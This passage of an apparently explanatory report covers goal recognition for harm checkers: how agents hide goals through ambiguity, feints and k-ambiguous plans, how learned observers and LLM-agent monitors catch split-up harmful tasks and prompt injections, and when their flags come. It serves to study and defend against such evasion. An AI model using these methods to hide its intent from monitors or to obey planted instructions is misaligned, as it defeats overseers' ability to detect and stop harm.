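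DRACO trains a separate neural network to pursue each goal and picks the goal whose network would most probably have produced the observed run. BG-GRAML is a variant of GC-GRAML. Neither DRACO nor BG-GRAML is best throughout, and DRACO's accuracy in the obstacle maze fell slightly when it was given the full run. Two other recognisers in the suite each had the same accuracy at every observation level in both mazes and on the parking task, which suggests that the extra steps did not affect their answers.

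### When the estimate settles

A harm checker works online, so its recogniser must make a new prediction after every action. In *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*, Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025) define online recognition as the case where the observations form a prefix of the plan and the plan's length is unknown. Without the length, the usual accuracy figures are hard to apply during a run. A company may know that its recogniser is right 90 per cent of the time after 70 per cent of a plan, but when the agent proposes its seventh action, the company doesn't know whether the plan has ten actions or forty.

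*Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) uses two other measures. The first, convergence, is the number of observations left when the recogniser's answer settles on the true goal, or 0 if it never does. A higher number means earlier recognition. The second is how often the recogniser ranks the true goal first during the run. Vered and Kaminka tested variants of their method on 220 routes through a three-dimensional environment, each with 20 to 76 observed points.

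The grid from the earlier sections shows how these measures work. The agent starts at (0,0) and goes to A at (4,4), while the other candidate is B at (−4,4). The candidates are ranked after each move. If the agent moves up twice and then right, A moves into first place on the third of eight moves and stays there. The answer settles with five moves to go, and A is first in six of the eight rankings. If the agent makes all four upward moves before turning right, A moves into first place only on the fifth move, so the answer settles with three moves to go and A is first in four of the eight rankings.

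Both measures use only the ranking of goals, so they don't test whether the probabilities are reasonable. Vered and Kaminka score a goal by dividing the length of the shortest route from the start by the length of the observed route plus its shortest continuation to the goal. At (1,2), this gives 8/8 = 1 for A and 8/10 = 0.8 for B. Dividing each score by their total gives A a probability of 56 per cent, whereas the exponential formula used earlier gave 88 per cent. Both recognisers rank A first, so they score equally on both measures at this point. But a checker that weighs the expected harm of allowing an action against the harm of blocking it could reach different decisions depending on which probability it uses.

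A checker also can't use convergence to decide when to trust an answer, because an answer has settled only if it won't change again, and that can't be known until the run is over. One of Vered and Kaminka's time-saving methods makes early errors more harmful by permanently dropping a goal when the agent appears to move away from it. They call this risky because, if the dropped goal was the true one, the recogniser will be wrong even after observing the entire route.

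Serina and colleagues stress that a recogniser must also be fast, because the agent continues to act while it calculates. A harm checker can hold the agent's next action while it decides, but slow recognition then delays all the honest work. Their recogniser, CLERNet, is a neural network that reads one action at a time and predicts which facts will be part of the final goal. Its training data label each action with the goal facts it helps bring about, even several steps later. In the RED plan, for example, taking E off A contributes to having E on D. Serina and colleagues report that CLERNet generally settled on its answer earlier and ran faster than the best previous method on several standard domains.

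Serina, Chiari and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems* that online recognisers generally assume the agent is cooperative or unaware of the observer. These measurements therefore apply to agents that don't try to delay recognition.

### Recognition just before the goal

Even with a cooperative agent, a recogniser can settle too late to be useful. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, give an invented example set in a smart home. A resident fetches a beer, drinks it in front of the television, has a second one and then walks to the toilet. The candidate goals are preparing a meal, watching television, having a shower and using the toilet, all with equal priors. Wilken and colleagues applied two cost-based recognisers, which gave identical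 results:

| Actions observed | Meal | Television | Shower | Toilet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 29 | 32% | 4% | 32% | 32% |
| 31 | 6% | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| 32 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 33 | 0% | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| 34 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% |

Using the toilet became the top-ranked goal only at the 33rd action, when the resident had arrived in front of it. The first 28 actions, including both beers, hadn't favoured any goal, because no plan for using a toilet requires a drink. Cost-based recognisers count such actions as equally wasteful for every goal. Deleting the export record in the office is informative in the same way as arriving at the toilet.

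Wilken and colleagues then added a statistical model that links facts about the home to goals, so that drinking beer raises the probability of a visit to the toilet. With it, the toilet ranked first among the goals from the 29th action, four steps earlier than without it, although with a probability of only 32 per cent. They had no data for the example and set the model's numbers by hand, so the example shows how earlier recognition could work but doesn't measure how much a trained model would help.

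A test with real behaviour used recordings of people cooking one of five recipes, with average lengths between 58 and 111 actions. An answer counted as correct only if the true recipe ranked first without a tie, which is stricter than the standard definition of accuracy. The statistical model did better than the cost-based method for roughly the first 10 to 20 per cent of a recording, and worse after that. A weighted combination of the two was always at least about as accurate as the better one. When the statistical model was trained on three to seven complete recordings, the combination clearly outperformed both methods in part of the early range, between 3 and 30 per cent of a recording.

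These results are encouraging for a company with few examples of a harmful plan, since even three recordings were enough to improve early recognition. But cooks follow a recipe fairly openly, and a company may learn much less about the next theft from a handful of past ones. More complex methods were not necessarily better. A neural network of the same general type as the one in CLERNet never exceeded 25 per cent accuracy on the recordings, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

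The kitchen test also shows that more observations can make a recogniser less accurate. The accuracy of Ramírez and Geffner's method fell once it had observed more than 20 per cent of a recording. The additional actions were informative in principle, but they made the planning problems so large that the planner couldn't always find a good plan, or any plan, within its 340-second limit. The other cost-based method, which plans onward from the current state, coped better.

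### Test sets built from one plan per goal

Most recognition tests cover only a small fraction of the ways an agent could reach a goal. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that all existing data sets for the task contain plans from similar planning programs, which tend to produce particular kinds of plan. A recogniser may do well on those plans and badly on others for the same goal. On the grid, the two routes to A were equally short, but one revealed the goal two moves sooner. A test with only one route to A would not show that difference.

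Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore took the goals from an older test set and generated five plans for each, using a planner that can find many good plans for one problem. In one Blocks World example, the possible goals were stacks that spell DRAW, RAW, ROW and EAR. The true goal was DRAW, and they randomly removed half the actions from each of its five plans. The landmark method identified DRAW in only one of the five cases. The mistake is understandable because an agent that builds DRAW from the bottom up completes RAW on the way.

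They then repeated the test across the whole set, giving the recogniser credit for a goal only if it identified the goal in a minimum number of the five versions. Precision fell sharply as they raised that number:

| Actions shown | Right in at least 1 of 5 | Right in at least 3 of 5 | Right in all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
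| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

A recogniser given half the actions may well identify a goal when the actor follows one plan but miss it when the actor follows another, whereas the choice of plan hardly matters once the recogniser is given every action. This matters for a harm checker because a company can't assume that a future thief will follow the same steps as the one in its test data.

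The evidence that the old data sets favour particular planners is weaker. Getting five versions right is harder than getting one right, so scores would fall even if the original planner had no bias. Each version also lost a different random selection of actions, which must account for some of the variation. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that the landmark method was 85 per cent accurate on the old set at the 10 per cent level and 95 per cent accurate at the 50 per cent level. On the new set, it scored 82 and 97 per cent when it had to be right in three of five versions, and 76 and 91 per cent when it had to be right in all five. Accuracy was clearly lower at both levels only when all five had to be right.

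These accuracy figures also aren't comparable with those in the language-model study, because Abdelwahed and colleagues count how many candidate goals the recogniser correctly labels as true or false. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that labelled every goal false would be right about 19 of them and score 95 per cent. They tested only the landmark method, so it remains unclear how much other recognisers, including language models, depend on the route an agent takes.

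## How deliberate obfuscation lowers accuracy

Most tests of recognisers use agents that don't try to hide their goals. An agent that knows about the observer can choose its actions so that its goal stays unclear for longer. On the grid, it can hide its goal for half the trip without taking any extra steps. If the observer sees every move and the goals are far enough apart, the agent can't hide its goal until the end. A harm checker often can't rely on either condition.

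### Ambiguity and false goals

An agent can hide its goal by choosing actions that suit several goals equally well, or by appearing to pursue a false goal. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, take this distinction from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who called the first method dissimulation ("hiding the true") and the second simulation ("showing the false").

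The second method requires more knowledge. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) explains that an agent can stay ambiguous if it knows what the observer sees and which goals the observer considers possible. To make a false goal look more likely than the true one, the agent also needs to know how the observer infers goals from actions.

### The last deceptive point

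Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, gave both methods a common measure. They assume a naive observer, which runs a probabilistic recogniser and never suspects a trick. A step is deceptive if, after it, the true goal g* is no more likely than some other goal g:

P(g* | Ω) ≤ P(g | Ω).

The last deceptive point is the last point on the path where this holds. Every path has one, even if it is only the starting point, where the goals may tie. After the last deceptive point, the recogniser ranks the true goal first at every step.

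On the grid, with A at (4,4), B at (−4,4) and the same cost-based recogniser as before, three routes from (0,0) to A show what an agent can gain by hiding:

| Route to A | Total steps | Steps after which A is no more likely than B | Steps left after the last deceptive point | Average of P(B) − P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and up in turn | 8 | 0 | 8 | −0.93 |
| Four up, then four right | 8 | 4 | 4 | −0.47 |
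| One left, four up, then five right | 10 | 6 | 4 | +0.01 |

The second route stays ambiguous on the column x = 0 for four of the eight steps, at no extra cost.

The third route begins with a one-cell feint towards B. For the first five steps, the recogniser gives A a probability of only 12 per cent. The goals tie on the sixth step, when the agent returns to the middle column at (0,4), and A then takes the lead. The feint adds two steps to both the trip and the period in which A isn't ahead, but the last deceptive point is still four steps from A. A two-cell feint would make the trip 12 steps long and keep A from leading for the first eight, but the last four would still reveal the goal.

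This matters when interpreting experiments that report accuracy by the share of a path observed. The goals tie halfway along the second route, and the recogniser assigns high confidence to the wrong goal halfway along the third, so the feint leads to much lower accuracy by that measure. But a harm checker that can block any step up to the last still has the same number of steps in which to act.

### The radius around the goal

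The feint can't bring the last deceptive point closer to the real goal, because each goal has a radius within which it must look most likely. Masters and Sardina show in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019) that an observer can calculate this radius from the distances between the start and the candidate goals, without any probabilities.

With equal priors, A leads B at cell n when

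c(n, A) − c(s, A) < c(n, B) − c(s, B),

where s is the start and c is the lowest cost between two cells. A trip from A to B by way of n can't be shorter than the direct trip, so c(n, A) + c(n, B) ≥ c(A, B). Together, these two facts mean that A is certain to lead whenever

c(n, A) < ½ [c(A, B) + c(s, A) − c(s, B)].

If there are more than two goals, the radius is the smallest such value over the other goals. On the grid, the radius is ½(8 + 8 − 8) = 4, so A leads at every cell fewer than four steps from A, whatever route the agent took. The cell (0,4) is exactly four steps from A, so no route can be more deceptive at the end than the second route.

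The radius shrinks when the goals are close together. If B were at (2,4), two steps short of A, the radius would be ½(2 + 8 − 6) = 2. An agent that walked through B on its way to A would then give the observer only one step of notice before its last step.

The observer also gets less warning when the true goal is rare. Suppose that only 1 agent in 100 goes to A and the rest go to B. When an agent on the ambiguous route reaches (2,4), the probability that it is going to A is still only 36 per cent. A becomes the more likely goal at (3,4), one step before the end. The last deceptive point is now two steps from A instead of four, although the agent has done nothing more to hide its goal.

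A harm checker doesn't have to wait for the last deceptive point, because it can act on a harmful goal that isn't the most likely one. Ambiguity between A and B leaves the probability of A at its prior, 1 per cent, while the feint lowers it to about 0.14 per cent. A checker that blocks at 1 per cent would stop the ambiguous agent, along with every honest agent that walks up the middle column, but it would let the feinting agent continue until that agent turned back.

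### Plans that fit at least k goals

Kulkarni and colleagues extended deliberate ambiguity from paths to general planning problems. In their setting, the observer gets only coarse information, so different actions can look the same. After each observation, it keeps a belief state, the set of all states it can't rule out. Sreedharan and colleagues define a plan as k-ambiguous if it reaches the true goal and leaves the observer with a final belief state b in which at least k candidate goals are still possible:

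|{g ∈ G : some state in b satisfies g}| ≥ k.

Suppose the observer of the grid sees the agent's row but not its column. An agent that goes to A produces four observations of an upward move and four in which the row stays the same. An agent that goes to B can produce the same sequence, so the plan is 2-ambiguous and the goals are still tied when the agent arrives. The radius gives no protection here because it depends on seeing how far the agent is from each goal.

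Sreedharan and colleagues consider an observer that also knows the agent's planning method. It could run the method once for each candidate goal and check which run produces the observations it received. They show that if the method is randomised, even an observer with unlimited computing power identifies the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k, provided that the goals are independent. The bound covers only what the observer can learn from the actions, and a company may have other evidence, for example if it can look up who owns an outside folder.

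The agent can hide less when the observer sees more detail. In one example, a truck has to deliver two packages, and there are two packages at each of two factories. One observer can't tell any of the packages apart. Another has a database of barcodes that shows which factory each package came from. If the truck loads both packages at the same factory, its plan is ambiguous to the first observer, but the second knows exactly which two packages it is carrying. If the observations are detailed enough, there may be no k-ambiguous plan.

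An agent can also hide its plan from an observer that already has its goal. Sreedharan and colleagues define such a plan as one whose observations fit at least a set number of plans for the same goal, any two of which differ by at least a set amount. A harm checker that has identified the goal may therefore still be unable to identify which step to block.

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that use landmarks, centroids and minimum covering states to look for deceptive plans in any domain that a planner can handle. A centroid is a state with the lowest average cost to the candidate goals, and a minimum covering state keeps the cost to the furthest candidate as low as possible. On the grid, the ambiguous route leads to the minimum covering state, (0,4), which is four steps from both goals. Price and colleagues rate a plan by how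 much deception it achieves relative to its cost. They tested their methods on widely different domains and give guidelines for when to use each method.

### Erdmann's lemma

A result in Erdmann's *Topology of Privacy* (2017) seems to give a deceptive agent much more freedom. It concerns fully controllable graphs, in which an agent can get from any state to any other even though some actions have uncertain outcomes. A complete strategy for one goal assigns an action to each state other than the goal, so in a graph with n states it contains at least n − 1 actions.

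Erdmann proves that every goal in such a graph has a complete strategy of n − 1 actions, and an order for revealing them, that keeps the goal uncertain until the agent reveals the last action. After the agent has revealed i actions, any of the n − i states without a revealed action could be the goal.

For example, an agent might move through four rooms in a ring, each with a one-way door to the next. To reach room 4 from anywhere, it needs three rules, which are to go through the door in rooms 1, 2 and 3. If it reveals only the rule for room 1, its goal could be room 2, 3 or 4. Revealing a second rule leaves two possible goals, and revealing the third leaves one.

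However, the lemma assumes that the agent controls the order in which the observer learns of its actions. Erdmann warns that an observer who sees actions as the agent carries them out may work out the strategy sooner. If the agent in the ring starts in room 3, it goes through one door and stops in room 4, so its goal is clear after one move. To keep hiding it, the agent would have to walk past its goal and come back. A harm checker that every action must pass through sees the actions in the order of execution, so the lemma doesn't show that an agent could keep the checker uncertain for n − 1 steps. The lemma is more relevant to a reviewer who reads an agent's plan in the order the agent chooses.

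### Measured drops in recognition

Liu and colleagues tested how well the two methods work by comparing an honest agent with three deceptive ones on 40 grid maps of up to 100 by 100 cells and on 10 Pac-Man maps. The first deceptive agent stayed ambiguous and always chose an action that made some progress towards its true goal. The other two mixed progress with deliberately irrational moves, one using a small proportion of them and the other a larger proportion.

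Their main measure was the one in the last column of the table above, the probability of the most likely false goal minus that of the true goal, averaged over the run:

| Agent | Average lead of the best false goal over the true one |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguous | −0.16 |
| Mildly irrational | −0.13 |
| Strongly irrational | −0.009 |

All three deceptive agents did better than the honest one, though for the ambiguous agent the difference was only about half the typical variation between maps. Even the strongly irrational agent only made the false goal seem as likely as the true one on average. For every agent, the true goal became easier to identify as the recogniser saw more of the path, and by the 75 per cent mark it seemed more likely than the false goal on average.

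The strongly irrational agent achieved its result by taking much longer paths, on some maps more than four times as long as the honest one. The ambiguous agent took shorter paths than either irrational agent. Again, the share of the path observed can mislead. If a path is four times the honest length, its final quarter is as long as the whole honest path, so an observer who recognises the goal at the 75 per cent mark still has plenty of time before the agent arrives.

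Liu and colleagues then replaced the recogniser with 69 people, who each judged 38 partly completed paths on the grid maps and were told that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, the participants did little better than chance. When the deceptive agents had completed 75 per cent of the path, the participants still rated a false destination above the true one, averaged over the paths, although the deception no longer worked on the recogniser by then.

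The warning also made participants distrust honest agents. Early in the path, they rated a false destination above the true one even when the agent was walking straight to its goal, presumably because they expected a feint. A harm checker that suspects every agent of deception could make the same mistake, and honest agents are far more common than thieves. But the participants were paid a flat US$4 and had little reason to try hard, so a trained investigator might do better.

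### Recognisers that expect wasted steps

One response to obfuscation is to stop assuming that agents act efficiently. Masters and Sardina's *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* shows that even slightly wasteful behaviour can lead cost-based recognisers to counterintuitive answers. It proposes a rationality measure, which estimates how wasteful the agent is, so the recogniser can be less confident when the agent's behaviour makes little sense.

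On the grid, this measure helps little against deception. It counts a run as irrational only if the run is inefficient for every candidate goal, since the observer doesn't know which goal is true. The ambiguous route never wastes a step, so the measure detects nothing. During the feint, the agent's first five steps are on a shortest route to B, so its behaviour again seems perfectly rational. The first sign of waste comes on the sixth step, when the agent turns back, and by then the ordinary recogniser has also stopped favouring B.

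After that, the adjustment can delay recognition. If the recogniser had responded to the waste by halving β, the assumed strength of the agent's preference for efficient plans, it would give A a probability of 73 per cent instead of 88 when the agent moves on to (1,4). The adjustment is better suited to agents that wander, like Liu and colleagues' irrational ones. It prevents the recogniser from giving a false goal a high probability because of erratic moves, though it doesn't identify the true goal.

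A company could instead limit how many steps an agent may take. On the grid, a limit of eight steps rules out the feint but not the ambiguous route. A limit of ten would allow a one-cell feint. Honest agents need some spare steps for mistakes, but a deceptive agent can use those steps too.

### Observers that learn over repeated encounters

The observer can also learn from experience. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested this on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with large obstacles and five candidate goals. The observer was a neural network trained on honest, shortest paths. In each encounter, it saw the first 40 to 60 per cent of the agent's path and gave a probability for each goal. It then saw the full path and the true goal, and updated itself. Cao and colleagues ran each 400-encounter experiment 100 times.

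Liu and colleagues' ambiguous agent deceived this observer well at first, because the observer had hardly seen any deceptive behaviour. But the agent kept using much the same paths, and the observer learned to connect them with the true goal, so that by the last encounter it recognised the goal early in the path. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after every encounter also became less effective, because the observer had already improved by the time the agent adjusted.

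Cao and colleagues' own agent did better. It also learned how the observer tended to change between encounters and varied its paths accordingly. It kept the probability of the true goal lower than any other agent did throughout the 400 encounters, with only slightly longer paths.

In a second test, pursuers on the grid headed for whichever goal the observer thought most likely and tried to catch the agent on the way. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 encounters. The pursuers caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, though the rate rose most slowly for Cao and colleagues' agent, the best deceiver in the study.

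The design favoured the agent by giving it the observer's probabilities for all the goals after each encounter. A company can keep its checker's estimates secret, though an agent still learns something whenever the checker blocks it. The design also favoured the observer, which always found out the true goal. A company rarely has hundreds of encounters with the same thief, and it may never discover some of the thefts.

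It is also unclear how much the observer learned from the paths themselves. Cao and colleagues say in one place that the true goal was chosen at random for every encounter, and in another that the start and goal were chosen as a pair once per experiment. If the goal stayed the same, the observer could have improved simply by remembering it.

### From grids to digital tasks

The most reassuring result for an observer is that deception has to end once the agent is near the goal. The proof assumes that the distance between two points is the same in both directions, as it is on the grid, where an agent can always retrace its steps. Many digital actions, such as copying a table to an outsider, are irreversible. The distance between two states may then be 3 in one direction and infinite in the other, and the inequality behind the radius no longer holds. Masters and Sardina discuss the conditions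 under which their results carry over from paths to general planning.

In the office example, no radius protects the company, because a migration and a theft share every step up to the copy. If the two goals have equal priors, they stay equally probable until then, so the last deceptive point is the harmful step itself, which the thief reaches without any deception.

Only habits, such as deleting the export record, distinguish the two plans. An agent that knows what the observer looks for can change its habits with little or no effort, but it can't avoid its goal's landmarks. Landmarks are therefore more reliable evidence than habits when the agent is deceptive, even though habits may be more informative about an honest agent.

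Extra steps may also deter an office agent less than an agent on a grid. A courier who takes a path four times as long loses hours, but a program that makes a few dozen more harmless requests may lose only seconds, unless the company limits or charges for them. An agent on the grid must also eventually abandon the false goal to reach the true one, because it can stand in only one cell at a time. An office agent can treat the false goal as a second real goal and achieve both in the same run.

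Finally, the checker may miss some steps because the agent acts through an accomplice or a system that the checker doesn't cover. The checker is then like the observer who sees only the agent's row, and the goals can remain equally likely to the end. In Keren and colleagues' intrusion problems, hidden actions kept goals ambiguous for longer even when agents did nothing to mislead. Geib and Goldman's method can infer some missing steps from their effects, but only if those effects show up in something the checker sees.

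## How monitors for language-model agents use the sequence

Language-model agents leave a detailed record called a trace. A typical agent writes a sentence or two about its next step, makes a tool call (a request to another program, such as a mail server or a search engine) and receives the tool's output. A monitor is a second system that reads the trace and flags anything harmful, and a monitor that can also stop the agent is a harm checker.

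A monitor for a language-model agent usually relies on what a language model or a smaller trained network has already learned about harmful behaviour, rather than on a domain model and a list of candidate goals. Some monitors use the trace to produce a single suspicion score, some to compare possible readings of the user's intent, and some to forecast when harm will occur.

### Testing when a monitor raises the alarm

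Most tests of monitors measure only whether the monitor flags a harmful trace. Pramod and colleagues at Oxford built a benchmark of about 6,200 synthetic traces that also tests when the monitor flags it. It covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful task into requests that would each pass a filter. In the other, known as prompt injection, the harmful instruction reaches the agent inside a tool's output.

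The split-up tasks start from 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of user requests in an existing data set, DecomposedHarm. The paper describes the harmful ones as human-checked decompositions of harmful agent tasks into seemingly benign sub-tasks. Each has three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, then wrote the agent's messages and the tools' outputs, so no tool ran. A second version of each harmful trace has harmless requests mixed in. The 2,828 injection traces continue recorded runs from AgentDojo. In 1,881, the agent obeys the planted instruction, and in the other 947 it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. The remaining 1,644 traces are copies of split-up tasks in which the agent refuses at some point.

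A flag counts as well timed only if it falls inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal. One trace in the benchmark has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts a phishing email in message 14 and commits to sending it in message 25. It later collects passwords from the replies, logs in, and sends the stolen data out in message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to 68. A flag on the draft is too early because the agent hasn't committed to anything harmful, and a flag on message 71 is too late. The median window is 10 messages long for split-up tasks and only 2 for injections.

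Each monitor gives messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and flags the trace when a score reaches a threshold. To compare monitors fairly, Pramod and colleagues considered only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 10 per cent, meaning that the monitor flags at most 10 per cent of harmless traces. These are the results for four monitors on split-up tasks, all using Gemma:

| What the monitor rates | Harmful traces caught | First flag in the window, best threshold | First flag in the window, threshold fixed in advance | First flag too early, threshold fixed in advance |
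|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| All the tasks so far, with the full history | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 88.8% |
| The agent's current action, with the full history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 74.0% |
| Quotations from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 52.0% |

The last monitor calls the model twice, first to pick out at least five quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent is, then to rate the agent from those quotations and the first user message. The design comes from Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better when given less information. This monitor scored 49.5 per cent, the best timing result for Gemma. With another model, Qwen3.6 27B, a monitor that rates the current action in light of the history reached 53.8 per cent.

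The "best threshold" column is optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the results, whereas a company has to choose beforehand. To imitate the company's position, the researchers set aside 58 harmless traces, fixed each threshold so that about 10 per cent of those would be flagged, and tested it on the rest. Timing became much worse for every monitor with access to the history. The monitor given one message then did better than the one that rates the current action with the full history, though partly because the latter's threshold turned out too low and flagged 13 per cent of harmless traces.

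### How much a single message reveals

The per-action monitor, which sees one message at a time, catches 78.4 per cent of the harmful traces. This suggests that most harmful traces in this benchmark contain at least one step that looks bad without context. The result weakens the strong claim that per-action checks cannot detect harm spread over several steps, but it doesn't affect the logical argument, which concerns harmful and harmless runs that propose the same action.

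Pramod and colleagues' definition of a split-up task requires that no single request achieve the harmful goal, but it allows a single request to look suspicious. In the phishing example, the email to employees is a warning sign even to a reader who has seen nothing else. The monitor also sees more than the action itself, because an agent often states in its message what it is about to do.

The history still removes about four-fifths of the misses. The monitor given one message misses 21.6 per cent of harmful traces, while the one that rates all the tasks so far misses 4.4 per cent. On split-up tasks, adding the history also raised the AUC on all nine language models that ran both monitors, by between 0.033 and 0.089. The AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful trace above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Mixing in harmless requests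 lowered the share of traces caught by only 1 to 5 percentage points on Gemma, so the monitors seem to work even when the harmful steps aren't adjacent.

The figure of 78.4 per cent is also less certain than it looks. When Pramod and colleagues resampled the traces to estimate uncertainty, no threshold kept the one-message monitor within the 10 per cent limit in 12 per cent of the resamples. One model wrote all the agents' messages, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good performance on the benchmark does not show how a monitor would perform against an intentional adversary. A direct test of the strong claim would need pairs of harmful and harmless runs that share every step up to the harm, like the migration and the theft in the office.

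A company can run a one-message monitor on its past incidents to see how many it catches. If it catches most of them, checking each action separately already prevents much of the harm, and a composition-aware check is worth adding only if it catches enough of the rest.

### Why first flags come too early

Nearly all the badly timed flags are early. With thresholds fixed in advance, each of the four Gemma monitors raises a late flag on at most 2 per cent of harmful traces.

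Pramod and colleagues examined the causes of 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a forged document or searching for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label marking the start of the window was a few steps late. One had no basis. In most of these cases, the monitor had detected that the trace was heading toward harm before the agent did anything that counted as harmful.

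The full-history monitor that rates all the tasks so far looks especially bad partly because of how the benchmark counts flags. The monitor scores user messages as well as the agent's, and it often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. Only an agent's message can start the window, so this flag comes one message too early. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's best timing result rose from 16.6 to 41.0 per cent.

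The start of the window is uncertain too. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, chose the starting message for the split-up tasks. Another model independently labelled 40 traces and picked exactly the same message in 67.5 per cent of them. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the best timing results of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

Flagging a harmful trace too early still prevents the harm if the monitor blocks the agent, so it is a less serious error than missing the trace. But the earlier a monitor reacts, the more often it will stop people whose agents would never have done harm. An early flag may also point an investigator to the wrong step.

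### The user's plan and the agent's plan

A trace can contain evidence of both the user's plan and the agent's, and the two may differ, as when a user pursues a harmful goal and the agent declines to help. A monitor that rates all the tasks so far mainly recognises the user's goal, but a checker that judges the agent's actions must predict what the agent will do.

Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful traces, kept everything up to the agent's first harmful commitment, and replaced that commitment with a refusal. The agent never does anything harmful in the edited traces, so they count any flag as a false alarm. On Gemma, at thresholds that flag at most 10 per cent of ordinary harmless traces, the one-message monitor flagged 28.1 per cent of the edited traces. The monitor that rates the current action with the full history flagged 46.9 per cent, and the one that rates all the tasks so far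 flagged 95.1 per cent. On most of the other language models, monitors that rate the agent's action flagged between 28 and 48 per cent.

Monitors that rate the agent's action raised these alarms before the refusal, on the preparation that both versions of the trace share. They almost never flagged the refusal itself. The monitor that rates all the tasks did flag it, giving the refusal message an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on nine of ten language models. A refusal usually states the agent's concern, for example that the requests appear to enable fraud, and a monitor asked about the user's intent treats this as confirmation that the intent is harmful.

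Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on its purpose. A company that wants to know which users ask for help with fraud would probably welcome it. But the flag is useless for deciding what to do about the agent's next action, since there is nothing to stop, and it takes up a reviewer's time.

The two plans differ even more on the injection traces. Every trace contains a planted instruction, which the agent ignores in the harmless ones. The monitor that rates all the tasks so far had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing. It gave the highest possible score to 63 per cent of the harmless traces, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10 per cent. Pramod and colleagues also gave a monitor the same history but asked it about the agent's current action. That monitor had an AUC of 0.985 and caught 99.7 per cent of the harmful traces, with the first flag inside the window in 94.9 per cent.

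The one-message monitor caught 81.5 per cent of the harmful injections and placed its first flag inside the window in 62.4 per cent. It did far better than the full-history monitor that rated the tasks. For these traces, what the monitor judged mattered more than how much of the sequence it received.

### Comparing two readings of a conversation

A suspicion score doesn't show what innocent explanation the monitor considered, if it considered one. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a chat model to consider one every time. TRACE is not a separate monitor. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. It works through four steps:

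1. It looks for signs of manipulation from a fixed list of eleven, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking requests.
2. It makes the strongest case for a benign reading of the conversation and for an adversarial one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the whole conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers fully if the risk is 1 or 2, answers only in general terms if it is 3, and declines if it is 4 or 5.

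This amounts to goal recognition with two very broad candidate goals. Unlike posteriors, the two scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Both can be high when the evidence is strong but ambiguous, or low when there is little evidence for either goal. Posteriors of 50 per cent each would hide that difference, as they did on the grid when the agent walked away from both goals. TRACE doesn't predict the user's next requests, so it doesn't recognise a plan.

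For training, Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 conversations in which an attacker tried to get harmful help, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive subjects with harmless aims. They cut the conversations into prefixes, each ending with a user message, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an assessment of each prefix. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to imitate these assessments. They then trained it further with rewards for matching the correct risk score and signs of manipulation and for replying appropriately. The penalty for rating the risk one point too low was twice the penalty for rating it one point too high.

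They tested the resulting model on 120 harmful requests with seven automated attack methods, two of which hadn't contributed to the training data. An attack could make several attempts and counted as successful if any worked. The strongest comparison model was STAIR, which also reasons about safety before it answers.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, average | Harmless requests answered in full, average |
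|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without a defence | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE after imitation only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE after both stages | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Six of the seven attack methods succeeded least often against TRACE, and STAIR did better against the seventh. The two unfamiliar methods succeeded against TRACE in 20.0 and 19.2 per cent of cases, somewhat above the average. The same training cut the average attack success rate against another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0 to 13.8 per cent.

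The model's assessments also show evidence building up as the prefix gets longer. In conversations with an attacker, TRACE found at least one sign of manipulation in 4 per cent of first turns and 85 per cent of seventh turns. It answered 97 per cent of the first turns fully and declined 76 per cent of the seventh. In ordinary conversations, it found almost no signs at any stage.

The figures for harmless requests come from single messages, some of which only sound dangerous, so they provide little evidence about long conversations that move step by step into a sensitive subject for an honest reason. Such conversations would be the equivalent of the office migration, and a monitor that uses the sequence would be most likely to misjudge them.

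### Forecasting harm without naming a goal

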